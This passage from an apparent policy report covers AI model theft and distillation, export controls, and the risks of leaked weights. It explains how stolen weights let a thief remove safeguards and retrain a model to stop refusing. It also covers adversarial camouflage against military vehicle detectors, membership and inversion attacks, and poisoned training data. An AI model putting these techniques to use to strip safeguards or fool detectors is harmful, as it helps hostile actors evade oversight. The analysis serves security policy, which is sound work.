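The agencies' support makes Anthropic's accusation more credible, because they have intelligence that a private company lacks. The claim about the "core" is harder to assess, because the large numbers of exchanges show that the companies wanted the answers, but not how much worse their models would have been without them. The number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek is less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used for its own small models, although DeepSeek may have taken far more from other American companies.

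DeepSeek had denied a similar accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers said they hadn't trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though the web pages they used might have included text written by those models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China's government has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to hold back Chinese AI.

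Companies accused of improper distillation have a stronger defence in arguing that the practice is normal than in denying it. Fortune (2026) asks where improper distillation ends and standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic calls the technique legitimate. American companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. It is hard to explain why training on a book is acceptable if training on a chatbot's answers is theft. But this defence doesn't excuse false accounts, because a company that lies about who and where it is to get a service breaks the seller's terms, whatever it does with the answers.

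Anthropic now looks for coordinated accounts and repetitive prompts, checks some types of customer more carefully, and shares what it finds with other companies. These steps make large campaigns more expensive. Martindale points out that a developer can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to stop because those people were ordinary users. Anthropic is also trying to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers, which is difficult because a clear explanation helps a person and a model for much the same reasons.

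### What governments have done

The NSA and its partners in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024. It advises organisations to isolate where they store model weights and to harden the software that gives access to them. A further guide in May 2025 covered training data. This advice is voluntary. It helps against intruders and some careless insiders, but it doesn't stop distillation or prevent engineers from revealing algorithms in conversation.

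RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security rules and found that a working system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. American policy on AI model weights has plenty of advice but little verification or enforcement. In June, the Pentagon's Emil Michael said that companies have a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about models that others could turn into weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). The companies would largely have to enforce that responsibility themselves.

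In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of a proprietary model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from the US and close allies. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a trillion-weight model trained on 17 trillion tokens would just exceed that threshold. The rule exempted open-weight models. It would mainly have affected companies that wanted to run their best models in foreign data centres, where a host government might seize the machines or pressure the staff.

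The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule was too complex, would burden American companies and would damage relations with dozens of countries. The withdrawal removed a check on where companies may lawfully put their most valuable model weights. Because the rule worked through licences, it would not have stopped theft. It also would not have stopped distillation, in which the weights never leave the maker's servers.

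Later American measures responded to particular cases. The advisory of September 2026 describes how companies can recognise distillation campaigns, which should help against resellers and false accounts but not against purchased conversations. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup investor. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their debt. The sanctions make it riskier to fund a company built on stolen secrets, but they can't take back what a thief has learned, and they hardly affect a company that doesn't need American money.

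China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft would exempt technology that is already public, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

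The draft would give China's government a say when a company wants to install a restricted model in a foreign data centre. Like the abandoned American rule, it wouldn't prevent distillation through an ordinary account, and it couldn't recall weights that people have already downloaded. It could have more effect on future open releases, because the government can refuse even a simplified licence.

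## What does a leak threaten beyond commercial loss?

A company whose model leaks may lose customers and the money it spent on training. A leak can also harm people who never bought the model. A stolen language model can help a hostile state break into networks, and the stolen weights of a model that detects vehicles can help an army hide its tanks from it. The harm depends mostly on what leaks and how long it stays useful.

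### A capability without the cost

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to train the model. If an intelligence service stole a 70-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens and used it to read a billion tokens of intercepted messages a day, the reading would take 123 years to use as much computation as the training did. The thief also avoids paying for failed experiments. Experiments take up most of the computing budget at AI companies, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

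Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filters and monitoring on the maker's servers. The thief can also train the model to stop refusing requests, and nobody can cut off the thief's access or review how the model is used. AISI's Zero Energy tests, in which GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards disabled, repeatedly broke into a practice network, suggest what a thief could do with such a model.

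### What a stolen method is worth

A stolen training method mainly saves time. Suppose ordinary progress halves the computing power needed for a given result every 8 months, and a company finds a method that cuts it to a quarter. That equals two halvings, so a rival without the method would need 2 × 8 = 16 months of ordinary progress to catch up. In general, stealing a method that cuts computing power by a factor of k saves h × log₂ k months, where h is the halving time in months.

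*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) derives the 8-month figure from more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The fourfold method could therefore be equivalent to 10 to 28 months of algorithmic progress.

Later estimates of algorithmic progress use other data. *The Price of Progress* (2025) follows the falling price of running models on benchmarks, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale of ability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures the effects of individual innovations in small experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and gives a best guess. The highest figure is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the cheapest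 model to reach each level of ability.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Value of a fourfold method |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 times | 22 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 16 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 15 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 9 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 7 months |
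| MIRI | 60 times | 4 months |

Sixteen months is a reasonable figure but may well be too long. Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of progress ranges from 2 to 50 times a year, which makes the method worth between 4 and 24 months. Faster progress makes any one secret less valuable, because rivals find equivalent savings sooner, but it also creates more secrets to steal.

The calculation also assumes that a method saves the same proportion of computing at every scale, which is probably wrong. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A thief with few chips may therefore gain much less than the method's owner did. Better training data may account for much of the measured progress, and someone who steals only the method doesn't get the data.

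*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that better methods also weaken controls based on computing power. The export rule that the Trump administration withdrew applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Using the method that cuts computation fourfold, a developer could have trained an equally capable model with about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and stayed outside the rule. After enough such improvements, a group could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

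### Inputs that fool a detector

A detector that works well on ordinary pictures can fail on one that somebody has altered deliberately. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives a quick way to calculate the change:

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture as a list of numbers, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's weights. J is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient, ∇ₓ J, shows whether slightly raising each number in the picture would increase or reduce the loss. The attacker keeps only the gradient's signs, multiplies them by a small amount ε, and adds the result, η, to the picture.

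The change can be too small for a person to see because its effects add up across many pixels. A simple model might multiply each of 300,000 pixel values by a weight of plus or minus 0.001 and add the results. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 300,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 3. With random directions, most of the shifts would cancel out and the total would typically move by only about 0.005. In the 2014 experiments, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

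An attacker needs the weights to calculate the gradient directly, so a captured drone could be very useful to an enemy. Without the weights, an attacker can work on a similar model and hope that the result transfers to the real one. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports strong transfer, with camouflage patterns that cut a standard detection score by at least 47% on models the attackers hadn't used.

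An enemy can't edit the pixels inside a drone's camera, though, so it has to put a pattern on a real vehicle. The evidence on whether this works conflicts.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tests attacks made with full knowledge of the detector, which someone who stole it would have. In simulation, strips laid around a car worked best, cutting the detector's score by 86%. In the real world, a printed sheet about 1.2 metres long on the car's roof worked better, cutting the score by roughly 66–80%. The detector was YOLOv3, which is several years old. The camouflage researchers also saw a clear drop in confidence when they projected their patterns onto scale models, but they photographed the models with a smartphone, in much easier conditions than a drone would face.

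*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) found much weaker effects. It tested decals limited to colours a particular printer could produce and detail a camera could see from the air. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels across, so fine detail blurs. The study compared each decal with a control of the same size, because covering part of a roof with anything can confuse a detector. Across four detectors, the best decal succeeded only 2.6 percentage points more often than its control.

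The printed decals had no measurable effect in the physical test, but the test was too small to rule out a success rate as high as 13.3%, which is above the 12.1% seen in simulation. Earlier field tests reviewed in the paper also gave conflicting results on how well the attack survives printing.

If patterns transferred easily between models, an enemy could practise on a free public detector and would gain little from stealing the real one. The less easily patterns transfer, the more useful the real detector's weights are to an enemy, who could at least use them to try thousands of designs on a computer before painting a vehicle. A printed pattern still wouldn't hide the vehicle from radar or infrared cameras.

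### What a model reveals about its owner

An enemy can also learn from a stolen detector without designing any special pattern. Its engineers can photograph their own launchers under nets, in snow or beside farm machinery, run the pictures through the detector and see which launchers it misses. American soldiers had found in exercises that Maven struggled to identify tanks in snow. An enemy with the weights could find that out too, and might find weaknesses the Americans had missed. It could also look for cheap objects that the detector mistakes for launchers and use them as decoys.

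This may be more useful in war than printed patterns, since the vehicles need only ordinary nets and paint. But the test pictures must resemble the real sensor's, so testing against a radar detector requires radar images. The weights also don't reveal how high the drone flies or what score its operators require before they act. The Pentagon may find some of these weaknesses first in its SABER trials, but retraining every detector in the field takes time.

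A leak may also expose secret training data. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) describes membership attacks, which test whether a model was trained on a particular item. They exploit the fact that a model is often more confident about an item it was trained on than about a similar one it was not trained on. If a government obtained a language model that a foreign intelligence agency had retrained on secret files, it could test whether one of its own confidential memos was among them. A positive result would suggest that the agency had obtained the memo, perhaps through a spy or a broken cipher. Model inversion attacks recover the data itself, as researchers did when they extracted thousands of memorised passages from ChatGPT.

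Deleting an item from the training data afterwards can make matters worse. If a model stores only the average of 100 numbers, and that average drops from 50 to 49.9 when the owner removes one, anyone with both versions can calculate the missing number as 100 × 50 − 99 × 49.9 = 59.9. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which attackers used such updates to reconstruct deleted records in full. The research concerned simple models, and large ones are harder to reverse. But an enemy could get both versions of a military model by capturing one drone before the model is retrained and another afterwards.

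How much training data an enemy could recover from a leaked model depends on the model. A 10-megabyte detector trained on 100,000 one-megabyte pictures can hold at most a ten-thousandth of that data. A large language model can hold far more, and a single sentence recovered from it could expose a source.

### When an ability is itself a secret

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

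The companies told the US government about their findings and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Those precautions show that a model's ability can itself be a secret. To protect the discovery, the companies have to protect the model as well as the researchers' notes, because a thief who stole only the weights could remove the safeguards and set the model to work on the same problem. The thief might still fail, since the companies' researchers may have contributed a great deal to the discovery.

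Foreign code-breakers now know from the announcement alone that the weaknesses exist and that they needn't look for them in the post-quantum standards. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which other laboratories put more effort into a problem once they know that somebody has solved it. But without any announcement, organisations would have had no reason to hurry to replace the vulnerable systems.

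The NSA (2026) had warned three days earlier that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Replacing the cryptography protects new messages, but not a diplomatic cable that a foreign service recorded in 2024. The agency also warned about firmware, a device's built-in software. Devices use cryptographic signatures to check that firmware is genuine, and some need new hardware to switch to a new kind of signature. An enemy who can forge the old kind might get a radio to accept malicious software.

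According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), officials see no immediate threat, but researchers expect the attacks to improve. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new quantum-resistant standards by mid-2027, rather than several years from now. A copy of the models would be much more useful for attacking those systems before that date than after it.

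### Less time for testing

A country that loses its lead may feel that it can't spare the time to test carefully. A full 30-day government review under Executive Order 14409 uses up about 8% of a developer's 12-month lead, but a quarter of a four-month lead. If a rival has stolen the model itself, the developer has no lead left, and every week of testing seems to benefit only the rival.

A lead in AI can shrink quickly even without a theft. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those benchmarks don't prove that the gap in hacking had closed, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still well behind the best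 closed models in the joint British and American tests that July.

A shorter lead could plausibly reduce testing, but this is hard to demonstrate. A longer lead doesn't guarantee more testing. Hegseth told the Pentagon to put speed first while American companies were ahead. Officials can decide to hurry without a leak, though a leak would strengthen the case for it.

### Where the objections hold

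Sceptics point out that a thief still needs chips and skilled staff, that leads don't last, and that open models already offer much of the same ability. The strength of each objection depends on what the thief wants.

| What the thief gains | Needs many chips or experts? | Fades within months? | Available from open models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model to run | Some chips, fewer experts | Usually | Mostly, a few months later |
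| A training method | Yes | Usually | Partly, through published methods |
| A way to evade a detector | No | Only if the owner changes the detector | Partly, if it began as a public model |
| Secret training data | Some experts, few chips | No | No |
| A way to read recorded messages | Unclear | No | Unclear |

The need for chips is a strong objection when the thief has taken a training method. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. If a rival has a tenth of a company's computing power and needs four times as much computing for the same result, it is effectively 40 times behind. Stealing the company's more efficient method would reduce that gap to ten times. Epoch AI doubts that copying innovations can close a tenfold gap, partly because richer companies also copy useful ideas. Even a rival that understood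 a new method immediately might need three months for a training run.

Running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training one. With a rack or two of chips, a hostile intelligence service could use the model to attack a few valuable targets, though it couldn't offer the model to millions of people. A shortage of chips would hardly limit the use of a stolen detector, since an ordinary laptop can run one.

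Ideas also spread without theft. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. So a stolen method often gives a rival something it would soon have worked out anyway. Other leaks can do harm for longer, such as those that expose a spy's identity or a detector that an army may keep using on its drones for years.

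Open models weaken the case for guarding ordinary commercial ones. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average in Epoch AI's index of general ability. AISI found gaps of four to seven months in hacking ability. By these estimates, someone who steals a newly released model gets its abilities a few months before an open model offers about the same. That can still matter for hacking, because it may be enough time to exploit a flaw before anyone fixes it.

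The gap could be larger for models the companies haven't released, such as those that found the cryptographic weaknesses. Those models are probably the most important to protect, along with any model an agency has trained on secret data.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its Mythos Preview model had helped to develop. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other improved on an earlier attack against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so outsiders could study both at little risk.

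Outsiders can easily check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers a key. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a subtler result, such as the one on AES, is much harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof, but human experts often have to judge whether the theorem describes the real cipher. Because the companies are withholding the December findings, only a small group can check them. The NSA's warning supports the companies' claim that the problem is real, but outsiders can't judge how serious it is.

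Publishing attacks can also strengthen cryptography. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who welcomed AI's progress in code-breaking because the world is just now choosing new algorithms. If researchers attack the candidates in public, engineers can learn which ones to trust before deploying them widely. This is a strong argument for openness about proposed schemes, but a weaker one for openness about cryptography that billions of devices already use and can't replace in a week. The companies were therefore sensible to treat the July and December findings differently.

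Secrecy also puts allies at risk. Britain's banks and armed forces rely on much of the same cryptography as America's, but the companies worked out with Washington what to disclose and when. American officials may have good reason to keep the group small, since any government they add could leak. But an ally that learns late also fixes its networks late, and one insecure system can compromise a shared operation. AISI had a similar problem in the autumn, when it had to wait for models that American agencies could already test.

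The danger for the public is that officials can use a legitimate need for secrecy to hide embarrassing information. Voters need to know roughly how often a targeting system is wrong, but not the details of an attack or the weights of a detector. An error rate averaged over many conditions would be of little use to an enemy trying to hide a particular vehicle. A breakdown by weather and terrain would be more useful, so the Pentagon could reasonably show that only to Congress and cleared auditors.

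Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue that commercial models are themselves a military weakness. These models learn from enormous amounts of public text, including personal information about civilians that an enemy could use to find and track them. Attackers can tamper with that text before training, and contractors who rate a model's answers can damage it carelessly or deliberately. The armed forces can't trace all the data and labour behind a commercial model, although military engineering normally requires a record of where a system's parts came from. In this view, guarding the weights doesn't address these threats, because an attacker may already have corrupted the training text or can extract information by asking the model questions.

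Someone who steals a model's complete weights can run the model and calculate attacks on it directly. Attackers can also extract parameters through a model's public interface, but the best-known extraction from a commercial language model recovered only one layer. The argument that such extraction makes discussions about publishing weights "futile" therefore overstates the case against protecting them.

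The argument about traceability is much stronger. The later study of poisoned training documents supports it, although the backdoor in that study was fairly harmless. Secrecy makes the problem worse because a company that hides its training data from thieves usually hides it from its military customers too.

Khlaaf and colleagues want governments to consider building separate military models that aren't based on commercial ones. That would give the armed forces control over the training data, but such a model would probably be less capable, and they accept that it would still make errors and could leak data through its answers. A cheaper first step would be to let cleared inspectors examine a supplier's training data and records before the Pentagon puts the supplier's model on a secret network. The inspectors could search for known kinds of tampering and check who had been able to change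 the data, though they couldn't read all of its trillions of tokens.
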